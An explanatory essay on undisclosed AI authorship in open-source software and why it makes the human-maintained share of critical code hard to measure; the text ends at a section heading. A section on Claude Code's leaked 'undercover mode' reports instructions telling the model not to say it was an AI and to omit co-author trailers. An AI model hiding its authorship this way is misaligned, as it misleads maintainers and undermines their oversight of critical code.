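# How much critical software is maintained by humans, and whether undisclosed AI work makes that impossible to measure

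## The dead internet theory and its application to software

The dead internet theory, which began as a conspiracy theory on internet forums, claims that most online activity comes from machines posing as people. A more modest claim, that bots and generated text now make up a large part of the web, has outlasted the conspiracy theory. In 2026, some programmers began to apply this claim to software. They worry that AI systems write, review and repair more and more of the code the world depends on, often without disclosure, and that eventually nobody will be able to tell how much of it people still maintain.

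### The theory and what outlived it

Versions of the theory circulated on forums such as 4chan from the late 2010s. It took its present form in 2021, in a long post titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most Of The Internet Is Fake" on a small forum named Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. According to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, the post dated the internet's death to 2016 or early 2017 and called what remained "empty and devoid of people". The main claim of its author, who wrote as IlluminatiPirate, was that the US government was using AI to deceive the entire population of the world. No number of bots would prove that claim, and most people who use the phrase today have dropped it.

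The Atlantic brought the theory to a wide audience later that year with *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021). The article opened with three nearly identical tweets, each beginning "i hate texting", from accounts with interchangeable names and profile pictures. The tweets had roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 48,000 likes. People also copy popular jokes, so the similarity does not show whether people or bots wrote the tweets, and a good part of the theory's appeal comes from that uncertainty.

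James Ball, in Prospect's *Is anyone out there?* (2024), treated the theory as a thought experiment: if you were the last human online, how long would it take you to notice? He also described a mechanism that requires no government involvement. Automated systems produce clickable pages and images, bot accounts like and share them, and "clickfarms" use tens or hundreds of thousands of SIM cards to imitate the phones of real viewers. Advertisers then pay for an audience that may include no people. Two academics gave a similarly mild reading in The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web*. They took the theory to claim that the internet is no longer "for humans, by humans", rather than that most of your own conversations are fake. By January 2026, the computer scientist Hal Berghel of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, was defending the core of the theory,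 without the conspiracy, in *IEEE Computer*.

How much of this milder version is true depends on what one counts. Measured by traffic, bots are ahead of humans. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots when they overtook humans in June 2026. The French technology group Thales puts the bot share at 53% and dates the crossover to 2023. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) traced the disagreement to the lack of any standard measure and to the fact that no single company sees the whole web. Detection systems mostly catch bots that identify themselves or match a known signature, so a bot that imitates a human visitor well enough is counted as human. Request counts are also hard to compare with human activity, because one program can fetch thousands of pages while a person reads one. TechSpot's *Bots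 have officially overtaken humans on the internet* cautioned that Cloudflare's count of requests doesn't measure attention, time spent or the number of people.

Although bots make most of the requests, most webpages still show no AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on more than five million webpages sampled from 2019 to 2026. They corrected for the detectors' error rates, which they estimated partly from pages that predate 2022 and so should contain almost no AI text. They found that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites (those that other well-linked sites link to) and 27.5% on the least central (small-business, local-club and personal sites).

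### How open-source software is made

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use and change. A project keeps its code in a *repository*, which stores the current version and every past one. Most well-known projects now keep their repositories on GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns. Ronacher (2026), in *Before GitHub*, recalls keeping repositories, bug tickets and downloadable archives on a private installation before moving everything to GitHub, where the users and other programmers were. Because of that migration, a single site now holds much of the public record of who did what.

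Suppose a user finds that a program crashes whenever a file name contains an accented letter. The user copies the repository, edits a few lines and saves the edit as a *commit*, a recorded change to the code with a named author and a short message. To offer the fix to the project, the user opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to add the change. Other people read and comment on it in a *review*, while automated tests check that nothing else has broken. A *maintainer*, who has authority over the project's code, then refuses the change or *merges* it into the main copy. Maintainers also publish *releases*, the numbered versions that everybody else downloads, and most users get the fix only with the next one. This process puts names in the public record, but the name on a commit is whatever the author's own computer supplies.

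Most of the people doing this work are volunteers, as Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) noted, and they are usually behind. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the programmer who writes as spf13 describes opening GitHub's notifications one week and closing the tab again. Cobra, one of spf13's projects, had 243 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) and 118 open pull requests. A backlog like that gives maintainers, as well as outside contributors, a reason to hand work to AI. spf13 thinks AI tools can already do credible reviews, write fixes and sort issues.

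Volunteer projects matter so much because programmers seldom write what they can download. Someone building a payroll system will use free libraries to read dates, compress files and encrypt connections. Those libraries depend on others, so the payroll system ends up relying on packages its builder has never heard of. Since programs often need the same few basic functions, and a good free solution tends to crowd out the others, a very large number of programs can depend on a handful of small projects. When the credit bureau Equifax lost customers' data in a breach, it publicly blamed a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications that very few of those customers are likely to have heard of. Equifax had failed to install the fix, so the flaw was at most partly to blame. Vasilescu (2024) uses the case to introduce the pressures on maintainers.

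An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Given a task in ordinary language, it makes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. It can then write the commit message and open the pull request.

### From dead internet to dead GitHub

In *Dead GitHub Theory*, published on 18 January 2026, the programmer Korshakov (2026) applied the dead internet theory to code. Korshakov had started two open-source projects about ten years apart: Actor, a messaging app, and Happy, an encrypted app for using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code from a phone or browser. Actor attracted few contributions, while Happy attracts plenty. Korshakov reports that most contributions to Happy are now "vibecoded", meaning that the contributor described the wanted result to an agent and submitted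 the code it produced with little understanding of it.

The essay mentions the dead internet only in its title and alleges no government plot, but it shares the theory's complaint that an observer can no longer tell what is behind the thing on the screen. Korshakov concedes that bad pull requests have always existed, but maintainers used to recognise them at a glance. Now some look competent and seem to reflect an understanding of the problem, while others use a thousand lines for a ten-line fix. Security reports arrive with detailed technical evidence that a model has made up. A contribution also used to show that somebody had understood the code well enough to change it and could explain the change if it broke. When an agent writes the change, even the person who submits it may be unable to explain it.

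The most serious case in the essay concerns the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Someone submitted a change to the kernel without disclosing that a bot had generated it. A kernel developer and a maintainer both reviewed the change and missed a bug, which was found only when someone later read the code closely. The case shows that undisclosed AI work can get into even software this important, but not how often it does. Human-written bugs have also slipped past two reviewers many times.

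Korshakov expects things to get worse for economic reasons. A team that slows down to understand its code loses to one that doesn't, because customers can see that software arrives quickly and seems to work, but not how carefully it was made. Poorly understood code does its damage later, to whoever builds on top of it. This is the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking a little more from a shared resource and all of them bear the damage. The argument depends on the damage staying hidden long enough. Korshakov thinks the incentives reverse where the damage is terrible and immediately visible, and predicts that developers will stay careful with code for aviation, medical devices and other systems "where failure kills".

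The essay is weak evidence about software in general. It contains no counts, and its statement that personal projects are "almost entirely vibecoded" is an impression. The sample is also unusual because Happy is made for people who use a coding agent, and its contributors probably use one too.

Maintainers of other projects have described much the same thing, which offers some corroboration. Neil (2026) explains how a GitHub user can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them, and open pull requests with the fixes. The resulting profile looks like that of an engaged and capable programmer, though its owner may never have used the software. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) gives a maintainer's account of a popular directory of add-ons for AI models, where pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, with descriptions that read as if from a template.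 Because the directory is about AI, it is hardly a typical project either.

Projects have responded mostly by restricting contributions. Korshakov mentions that curl, a tool for transferring data, now requires contributors to disclose AI use, that the emulator QEMU bans AI-generated code because of doubts about licensing, and that the drawing tool tldraw decided to close all pull requests from outsiders automatically. ezyang (2026), in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, likewise describes projects that refuse every external contribution and others that ban offenders quickly. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub announced a setting that restricts pull requests to known collaborators or turns them off. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, points out in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that pull requests made GitHub popular.

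All these measures except curl's and QEMU's target strangers. They do nothing about a trusted maintainer who uses an agent and commits the result under their own name. The software case differs from the original theory, in which fake people talk to real ones, because a commit that an agent wrote may come from a real, well-known programmer who doesn't intend to deceive anyone and just didn't mention the tool.

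### The concern as an argument

None of these writers sets the worry out step by step. Applied to critical software, meaning roughly software whose failure would harm many other systems or people, it goes like this:

1. AI does a growing part of the work on critical software.
2. Much of that work is unmarked.
3. Nobody can reliably identify unmarked AI work, or estimate how much of it there is, by other means.
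4. So nobody can say what share of critical software is human-maintained.
5. That ignorance is harmful.

*Marked* AI work carries a machine-readable sign of its origin in the project's public record, such as a line in the commit message that names the agent. *Unmarked* AI work is recorded under a person's name with no such sign. The distinction matters because open source has been unusually easy to study. Vasilescu observed in 2024 that almost everything in it is archived and public. Researchers could also assume that a person had written each commit, except for those made by some simple and well-known bots. Premises (2) and (3) together mean that the archive remains, but researchers can no longer make this assumption.

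Premise (1) goes further than Korshakov, who expects careful people to remain responsible for the most dangerous software. Whether they can depends partly on the code that software shares with other programs. A carefully written hospital system may still load the same small free libraries as other software, and the Linux kernel, the source of Korshakov's worst example, runs underneath carefully and carelessly written programs alike.

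The conclusion in (4) does not require that AI does most of the work, or even much of it. Suppose that 5% of the commits to some group of critical projects carry an AI mark. If the marks are accurate, that figure is a *floor*: the true AI share is at least 5%, and people wrote at most 95%. For the rest, write *u* for the unmarked AI share, so that

human share = 95% − *u*.

Someone who knows nothing about *u* can say only that the human share is between 0 and 95%. That range is the same whether *u* is actually 1% or 60%, because the uncertainty comes from the missing marks and the lack of any other way to estimate *u*. Conversely, if agents wrote nine-tenths of all critical code and marked every line of it, (4) would be false. The growth in premise (1) is a reason to stop assuming that *u* is close to zero, which was a safe assumption a few years ago.

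Whether (4) holds depends on how wide the range of plausible estimates is. An estimate that put the human share between 80 and 90% would be good enough for most purposes, and (4) would then be wrong in any sense that matters. The answer also depends on what counts as human maintenance. The example counts commits by who wrote them, so a change that an agent wrote and a maintainer read line by line before merging counts as AI work, though many people would still call the project human-maintained.

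The step from (4) to (5) also assumes that someone, such as a company choosing which library to build on or a government deciding which projects to fund, would act differently if they knew the number. The step does not assume that AI maintains code worse than people do. Even if agents were better at it, a buyer who wanted to rely on them, or to know whom to call when they failed, would still have to find out which projects they maintained.

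## What "critical", "human-maintained" and "autonomous loop" mean

The share of critical software that people maintain depends on which projects count as critical and which work on them counts as human. Even with perfect records, those definitions can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Which software is critical

A simple measure is the number of *dependents*, the other programs that load a piece of software. It suits small shared libraries, and anyone can look it up for many of them because public package collections record which packages load which. But Plate (2022) pointed out in *Apples and apples?* that the count covers only open-source dependents. A bank, for example, doesn't publish what its private programs load. The count also misses software at the end of the chain. The program that controls a dialysis machine has no dependents because no other program loads it,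 but patients could die if it failed.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a more elaborate measure. The Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score* comes from one of its working groups and rates projects from 0 to 1, using an algorithm by Rob Pike, one of the designers of the programming language Go. It combines ten signals:

score = (1 / Σ*α*ᵢ) × Σ [ *α*ᵢ × log(1 + *S*ᵢ) / log(1 + max(*S*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ)) ]

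Here *S* is the project's value for a signal, *α* is the signal's weight and *T* is a ceiling above which a higher value adds nothing. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Contributors and dependents have a weight of 2 each. Age, weekly commits, comments per issue and the number of organisations that contributors belong to each have a weight of 1. Releases and two counts of recent issues each have 0.5, and time since the last update has −1. The dependents figure counts how often commit messages mention the project, usually when somebody moves to a new version of it. The working group admits this substitute is "hack-ish", but uses it because it also works for languages such as C that have no record of which packages load which.

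The score gives more weight to how active a project is than to how much it is needed. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, a list of critical projects that relies on the score, gives the example of a project with 4,000 contributors, about 97 commits a week and 39,830 mentions, which scores 0.84. Now suppose a library is ten years old and finished, with five contributors from one organisation, no recent activity and a last update two years ago. Even with half a million mentions, more than twelve times as many as the first project, it would score only 0.32, and a list built on the score would probably leave it out. Agents that produce a lot of commits would move a project up the list, but not far, because going from 10 commits a week to 100 adds only about 0.03.

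OpenSSF's published scores cover only projects on GitHub, and the Linux Foundation's index includes every project the foundation hosts, whatever its score.

The Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard instead looked inside the applications that organisations run. For their Census II, companies that scan software for open-source components supplied results from 2020, covering private firms and public bodies. This method reveals private use that a public count can't, but it favours older projects because developers tend to choose libraries early in an application's life. A third census followed in 2024.

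Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the score and Census II mostly pick out different software. The 1,342 census packages for which Plate could calculate a score averaged 0.45, and some scored as low as 0.02. Relatively few of the projects behind them were among the 200 highest-scoring in their programming language. The census also counts packages, while the score rates projects, and the census's 264 Java packages came from only 169 projects.

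The US government defines critical software by what it does. In 2021, under an executive order on cybersecurity, the National Institute of Standards and Technology listed attributes such as running with elevated privileges, controlling access to data and having privileged access to networks. Software is critical if it has, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of these attributes. The definition covers operating systems, web browsers and firewalls, however few customers they have, but not a library that only reads dates, even if many privileged programs include it.

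None of these lists includes all the software whose failure would do wide harm, so a figure for the share maintained by humans means little without the name of the list it covers. Researchers could accurately measure the human share of the top 200 projects by criticality score and still know very little about the packages in Census II.

### The tasks in maintenance

Maintenance includes *writing* a change, *reviewing* it, *accepting* it and *releasing* a version that contains it. Someone with the authority to accept, or merge, a change can do so without reading it. Somebody also has to sort bug reports, and in a busy project most of them are duplicates, misunderstandings or too vague to act on. Security reports need a quicker answer, preferably before attackers learn of the flaw.

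People can do some of these jobs while machines do others. The team that assigns public identification numbers to security flaws in the Linux kernel uses language models to look for commits that resemble earlier security fixes (Corbet 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). The search is tedious, and people who can do it can easily find more rewarding work. The models find fixes that developers have already made, so using them for this search doesn't change who wrote the code.

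Many people would include understanding in "human-maintained", although it isn't a step in this process. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, sets a demanding standard for it in *The Coming Loop* (June 2026). A person must be able to explain what a system does, under pressure, without first asking a model. A project could have a human read every change and still fail this test if each reader knew only a small part of the code. Ronacher concedes that many large systems were too big for any one person to understand before language models existed, so failing the test doesn't show that machines have taken over.

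### From fixed-rule bots to autonomous loops

Each task can also be more or less automated. A *fixed-rule bot* does the same thing whenever some condition holds. *Code completion* suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. An *assistant* answers requests in conversation, and the programmer decides what to copy into the project. An *agent* edits the files and runs the tests itself, then hands over the result. In an *autonomous loop*, a program keeps giving work to agents and decides, without a person, whether to continue.

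Some older tools need less human involvement than newer ones. A simple bot can run for years with nobody watching, whereas code completion uses a language model but needs somebody at the keyboard. The table gives examples of what a bot, an agent and a loop might do in each task. It omits code completion and assistants because a person using them still carries out every step.

| Task | Fixed-rule bot | Agent | Autonomous loop |
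|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Raises a library's version number | Fixes a bug, runs the tests and hands over the change | Has agents rewrite a change until a test or another model approves it |
| Reviewing | Checks formatting and test results | Comments on a change for a maintainer | Sends a change back and forth between a writing agent and a reviewing agent |
| Accepting | Merges when the tests pass | Recommends a decision to a maintainer | Merges when a model judges the work finished |
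| Releasing | Publishes a version every month | Drafts the release notes and prepares the files | Decides that enough has changed and publishes |
| Sorting bug reports | Labels reports by keyword | Tries to reproduce one reported bug | Works through the whole queue and closes reports |
| Answering security reports | Proposes the patched version of a library | Tests whether a reported flaw is real | Scans for flaws, patches them and scans again |

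Ronacher's essay is mainly about the difference between the last two columns. Every coding agent contains a loop, the cycle of editing and testing that ends when the model judges the task done and a person looks at the result. The other loop runs outside the agent. An agent takes a task from a queue and attempts it. When the agent stops, the *harness*, the program that runs the model, decides whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness can continue the session, add a message, start a new session with different context or send the task to another machine. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described working this way: "My job is to write loops."

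By this definition, running time doesn't matter. An agent is in an autonomous loop if a harness sends it back to work after two minutes because a second model rejected the result, but not if it works alone for half an hour and then hands its change to a programmer. A loop may also cover only some of the tasks, such as writing and revising a change and then opening a pull request, while the maintainer still decides whether to accept it.

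Ronacher finds that loops already work "astonishingly well" in some areas. One is porting, or translating a program into another programming language. Ronacher has used loops to port a library named MiniJinja to Go, and cites the reported move of parts of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from Zig to Rust. Loops also do well at security scanning, open-ended research and performance experiments, where a machine can repeatedly try a change, measure the speed and discard failures. The harness can base the next attempt on another model's assessment if there is no objective measure of success. Ronacher thinks the successful uses either transform existing code or produce code and findings that nobody means to keep for long.

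Ronacher has had little success using loops to write code meant to last. Suppose a program crashes because a stored date is empty. A model tends to add a check where the crash happened, when a better fix would prevent the program from storing an empty date. A loop repeats this kind of fix, and after enough rounds the program looks sturdier but is much harder to understand. Ronacher thinks hands-off tools were producing worse code in mid-2026 than in autumn 2025, because agents had begun to work for longer without interruption. This is one experienced programmer's judgement of the models available in June 2026. Ronacher offers no measurements and admits that it is partly a matter of taste.

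If Ronacher is right, autonomous loops are badly suited to critical libraries, whose code has to last, but that doesn't stop people from using them there. Ronacher describes engineers who respond to a failure in a running system by having a model read the logs, propose a cause and write a patch. Another machine often reviews the patch and sometimes merges it without human supervision.

### Hard cases

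Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping libraries up to date, is a fixed-rule bot that predates generative AI coding tools. When a library publishes a new version, Dependabot opens a pull request in the projects that use it. GitHub's documentation includes a script that approves every such request, and a project can also have GitHub merge them once the required tests pass. When a project uses both, no person reads or accepts the change, and no AI is involved.

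These bots are too common to ignore. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) counted 403,000 pull requests from Dependabot and about 89,000 from Copilot, the busiest AI account, in the 30 days to 10 March 2026. That count misses agents that work under a person's name. Even so, the formula 95% − *u* needs another subtraction for bots, because it treats everything that AI didn't do as human. This is easy where the bots have their own accounts, as Dependabot does.

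It is less clear how often people look at Dependabot's requests. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, a 2022 study of Dependabot, found that projects merged between 70% and 76% of them, depending on the type of update. In the Galaxy project, a platform for analysing scientific data, *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found a merge rate of 68.6% for Dependabot's requests and 88.7% for people's. The lower rate could mean that maintainers read the requests and refuse some, but Dependabot also closes its own requests when a newer version comes out. Half of the merged Dependabot requests went in within about eight hours, compared with seven for people's requests. This doesn't show whether anyone reviewed them, because a maintainer who checks requests a few hours later and a script waiting for slow tests could produce the same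 delay.

An update that a script approves and merges therefore counts as bot-written and unread. It may matter more than its size suggests, because changing the version number takes only a line or two but brings in every change to the library since the last version. Those changes may run to thousands of lines, and people may have written and reviewed all of them elsewhere.

**AUTOSEL** is a tool that suggests which human-written fixes to copy from the Linux kernel's main version, where new development happens, into older *stable* releases. According to Corbet's 2025 article, there are around 100 patches to consider every day, of which five or ten are suitable. Sasha Levin and Julia Lawall presented AUTOSEL in 2018, and it originally relied on word statistics and older neural networks. The version that Levin (2025) announced in May compares each new patch with past decisions and has several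 language models vote on it. If enough of them vote in favour, the patch goes to human maintainers.

Well before that, stable releases included changes that developers had not explicitly requested. Corbet (2021) found in *The core of the -stable debate* that only 259 of the 1,416 changes in the stable updates to version 5.13, or 18%, were tagged for inclusion. The stable maintainers had found the rest using machine learning and clues such as a note that a patch fixes an earlier one. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, objected that this overrode careful decisions by the developers who knew the code best.

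The machine's part can vary widely between proposals. On 20 April 2026, Levin (2026), in *[PATCH AUTOSEL 6.18] net*, sent maintainers a fix for a network driver in a batch of 86 patches. The patch lists Jon Hunter, an Nvidia engineer, as its author, and another developer had reviewed it for the main version. Below the description, the heading "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus" was followed only by an error message, because the tool had failed to produce an explanation. Another patch in the batch included a nine-phase analysis that ended in "YES".

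Maintainers can object to a proposal, but it goes through if they don't reply. The Linux kernel documentation for version 6.4 gave them 48 hours in the review round, on top of an earlier period for AUTOSEL's proposals. In an exchange that Tarreau quotes, Levin agreed to try lengthening that earlier period from 7 days to 14, but remarked that few replies arrived after the seventh day. Some maintainers clearly read the proposals. After the 2025 rewrite, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski complained that "easily 50%" of one batch seemed unsuitable, but called this a very subjective feeling. In July 2025 another developer, Machek (2025), asked what ensured that the person signing AUTOSEL's patches had reviewed them. The kernel's Code of Conduct Committee judged Machek's messages to be personal attacks, and nobody in the thread answered the question.

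AUTOSEL is therefore closer to an agent that sorts patches than to an autonomous loop. People presumably still write most of the code it handles, with exceptions such as a patch that Levin had a model write. They have also reviewed much of the code once, for the main version. It is uncertain whether anyone reads a given patch again before it enters an older release, which matters because a fix that is right for the newest kernel can break an older one.

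A maintainer who approves an agent's change without reading it has accepted it but hasn't reviewed it, though the project's history may look the same as if they had studied it for an hour. A change has had *effective human attention* if somebody read it closely enough to be able to object to it. That person doesn't have to catch every error, so the two people who missed the bug in the undisclosed AI change to the kernel still reviewed it.

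**Machine-found bugs.** The situation is almost the reverse in curl, the file-transfer tool. As far as Ronacher knows, AI plays no great part in developing its core, but its maintainers are overwhelmed by reports, most of them AI-generated. If a maintainer confirms such a report, writes the fix and has a colleague review it, the fix is human-written and human-read, even though an AI-generated report determined what the maintainer worked on that day. Counting commits would miss this influence. The arrangement may also change, since Ronacher expects maintainers to need machines at least to sort and reproduce the reports.

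### One hundred changes

Suppose a group of projects merges 100 changes in a month. A person wrote 15 of them alone and 25 with AI help. An agent wrote another 30. A person read 20 of those and approved the other 10 without reading them. A fixed-rule bot made and merged the remaining 30 with no person involved.

People wrote 15% of these changes without AI help, or 40% if changes written with AI help are included. They read 60%, assuming that the programmers who used AI help read what they submitted. The other 40% had no effective human attention, although a person accepted a quarter of those. The AI share also depends on what is counted. It is 30% if only the agent's changes count, or 55% if changes that people wrote with AI help are included.

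Counting lines gives another set of answers. If changes average 20 lines when people write them alone, 40 when people have AI help, 100 when the agent writes them and 2 when the bot does, the month's total is 4,360 lines.

| Measure | Share of changes | Share of lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written by a person alone | 15% | 7% |
| Written by a person, with or without AI help | 40% | 30% |
| Read by a person | 60% | 76% |
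| Accepted by a person | 70% | 99% |
| No effective human attention | 40% | 24% |

Counted by lines instead of changes, people wrote a smaller share of the code but read a larger share, because the agent's changes are long and the bot's are tiny. Lines aren't a better unit in general, because counting them gives too much weight to an agent's change that uses a thousand lines where ten would do, and almost no weight to an automatic update that brings in a whole new version of a library.

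If the unit is the project, the result also depends on how the unread changes are distributed. Suppose ten projects have ten changes each, people read 60% of the changes overall, and a project counts as human-maintained if a person read more than half of its changes. If each project has four unread changes, all ten qualify, but none would under a stricter rule that a person must read every change. If all 40 unread changes are in four projects, the other six qualify under either rule.

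## How AI work is marked, and why marks are missing

In the example of the hundred changes, the origin of each change was known. In a real project, it can be learned only from traces that tools and their users leave in the public record, and a lot of AI work leaves none.

### Four kinds of trace

GitHub's Copilot agent opens pull requests from its own *bot account*, as Dependabot does. But an agent that runs on a programmer's own computer normally works through the programmer's account, so any trace it leaves has to be in the commits.

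AI work can be marked in the commit message. By default, Claude Code ends the message of each commit it makes with a *trailer*, a structured line that begins "Co-Authored-By" and names Claude. Programmers already used this trailer to credit human colleagues, so a search for AI commits has to look for the tool's name as well as the trailer. Some projects prefer "Assisted-by" or "Generated-by" to distinguish tools from people.

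Aider, another coding agent, adds a *suffix to the author's name*. A commit with a suffix and a trailer might look like this:

```
Author: Maria Lopez (aider) <maria@example.org>

Fix crash on accented letters in file names

Assisted-by: LLM
```

A program can search thousands of commits for either mark in seconds. But both are ordinary text, so anyone who can write a commit can add, change or delete them.

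A project may also contain a *configuration file* for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions such as how to run the tests. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found agent configuration files in 775 of 2,000 popular GitHub repositories. Such a file suggests that somebody expected agents to work on the project, but it doesn't show which commits they worked on, if any. The file may even be meant to limit agents. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban*, report that JabRef, a reference manager, uses its AGENTS.md to forbid agents from writing entire pull requests.

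### Marks that overstate the machine's part

A count of marked commits is a lower bound on AI work only if the marks are accurate. The count would include human work if a tool added its name to commits it hadn't touched, or if a person typed the trailer by mistake. Even when a mark is accurate, the AI may have contributed very little to the commit.

In July 2026, as kernel developers argued about their own trailer for marking AI work, one of them asked on the mailing list how much help from a model should require it. The examples began with a patch that a model had written in one attempt and one that a person had carefully reviewed. Another developer asked whether the rule would also cover AI tools that only review code. Nobody had settled either question when the rule took effect, so contributors had to decide for themselves.

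Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a remedy in the discussion of Corbet's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026). Ryabitsev had taught an agent to list its jobs in brackets, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Another example lists only triage and tests, so a person could have written the whole fix. Without the lists, the two commits would carry the same mark. The shap project, a library for explaining machine-learning models, has Claude record its own involvement, with a category for advice that a person carried out.

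Counting commits with a plain "Assisted-by" trailer gives a minimum count of commits in which AI took some part, but not of commits that AI wrote. Bot accounts come closer to identifying the commits that AI wrote, although a person can add commits to a pull request that an agent opened.

### How marks go missing

Some tools let users turn the marks off. Claude Code has a setting that rewrites or removes its trailer, and Aider has one that leaves the author's name unchanged. Someone who turns the marks off, perhaps only because they dislike the clutter, will produce unmarked commits from then on.

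A tool can also mark only the commits it makes itself. If an agent edits the files and the programmer then commits them by hand, the tool cannot add its line. The same is true when a programmer copies a function from a chat window or accepts a code-completion suggestion.

Merging can remove a mark. In a *squash merge*, a maintainer combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Suppose an agent's trailer appears on three of a request's five commits, so 60% are marked as AI work. If the maintainer keeps only the request's title as the new commit message, the project's history gains one unmarked commit, and the AI share falls to 0%. If the trailer remains, the share rises to 100%, even though the combined commit includes the two changes the person made alone.

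Some maintainers deliberately remove the marks or have contributors remove them. Corbet mentioned at least one kernel maintainer who stripped "Assisted-by" lines from patches before applying them. According to Hora and colleagues, Requests, a Python library for fetching webpages, lets contributors use language models but requires them to delete any trailer that credits one as a co-author and to "take full ownership of every line". Many lists of critical software would include Requests, because a very large number of Python programs depend on it.

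Other contributors leave marks out because they expect trouble. Yang and colleagues note that labelling AI work can raise concerns about unequal treatment. They also describe a case at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. A member of its technical committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. A contributor who saw that reaction could reasonably decide not to disclose AI use in future work.

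The incentive to hide AI use is strongest where a project bans it. A contributor who admits to using a model can expect the change to be refused, but may well get it accepted by keeping quiet, because reviewers can seldom prove that a model was used. Marks would therefore be missing from such a project whether everyone obeyed the ban or some people secretly broke it.

### Claude Code's "undercover mode"

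At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, and programmers found a feature in it named "undercover mode". It applied only when Anthropic's own employees worked in public repositories. Its instructions told the model to keep internal codenames and unreleased version numbers out of its commit messages and pull requests. They also told it not to mention that it was an AI and to leave out co-author trailers.

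Anthropic may have wanted to protect internal information, since a trailer naming an unreleased model would reveal that model to anyone who looked. Theodore Tso raised a similar concern in the kernel discussion. He opposed making contributors name their model because some might be using unreleased products with secret names (quoted in Chehab, 2026), and suggested letting them leave the version out.

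On the other reading, Anthropic was hiding AI authorship from the projects that received the code. This fits the text of the instructions better, at least in its effect, because keeping products secret didn't require the model to avoid all mention of AI. A trailer that said only "LLM" would have revealed no codename. Whoever wrote the instructions may still have chosen the broadest rule just to prevent a leak. Anthropic attributed the publication of the code to human error in packaging the release, which doesn't show what the mode was for.

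The leaked code shows that an employer can make unmarked AI work the default, without any decision by the person whose name is on the commit. The code doesn't record how often employees used the mode in other people's projects, or whether they disclosed the AI's part in some other way.

### What projects ask for

Until recently, most contributors had no rule requiring them to disclose AI use. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, of which maintainers created eight in 2025 and 84 in 2026. When their study appeared in September 2026, 48.8% of the policies they examined required contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% stated that disclosure wasn't necessary, and 46.6% gave no guidance on disclosure.

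That 48.8% is a share of policies, not of projects. The researchers started with the 2,000 GitHub repositories that had the most stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. They excluded copies of other projects, repositories with fewer than 100 commits, and repositories with no commits in 2026. They then searched dedicated policy files, contribution guidelines and agent configuration files for AI rules, and read the matches to remove false ones. They found policies in 245 repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

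Of these, 137 required disclosure. Even if all 137 had come from the 2,000 repositories, that would be less than 7% of the repositories. The search will have missed some rules, such as those on a separate website, but most popular projects on GitHub apparently had no written requirement to disclose AI use. Stars are a poor guide to which projects are critical, because people who depend on a small library may never visit its page.

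Policies that require disclosure often ask for it where a later count would miss it. Sixty-eight named the pull request description as a place to disclose, while only 28 named the commit message. GitHub keeps pull request descriptions in its own records, so someone who copies the repository gets the commits without them. Policies also differ in what contributors must disclose. Some require the name of the tool, some require a description of how the contributor used it, and nine require the model version.

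The table compares the rules of eight projects. The rules come from Hora and colleagues and from an earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). The last column shows the result if contributors follow them exactly.

| Project | Rule on AI use | Mark in the commit history? |
|---|---|---|
| Nextcloud | Declare it in the pull request and add "Assisted-by" to each commit | Yes |
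| Apache Kafka | Add "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar trailer | Yes |
| RustPython | Add "Assisted-by" with the tool and model, but never "Co-authored-by" | Yes |
| Deno | Declare it in the pull request | Not required |
| Actual Budget | Declare it in the submission if AI generated a significant part | Not required |
| ClickHouse | No need to disclose | Not required |
| Requests | Remove co-author trailers that credit a model | No |
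| yt-dlp | No AI in any contribution | None should exist |

A researcher who searched only for "Co-authored-by" would find AI work in Kafka but miss it in RustPython, even if every contributor to both projects followed the disclosure rules. Rules that use words such as "significant" add to the difficulty. Godot, a toolkit for making video games, defines "substantial" code partly by its length and presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial, although a critical bug fix can easily be shorter than that.

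A few projects ask contributors how much of the work AI did. Kornia, a computer-vision library, has them choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Its maintainers acknowledge that the last two can be hard to tell apart and promise not to punish anyone over the distinction. PicoClaw, an AI assistant largely written by AI, also uses three levels, but every contributor has to pick one, including those who used no AI. This should make missing information easier to spot, because when an ordinary trailer is absent, readers can't tell whether the contributor used no AI or just didn't say.

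#### Bans and the reasons for them

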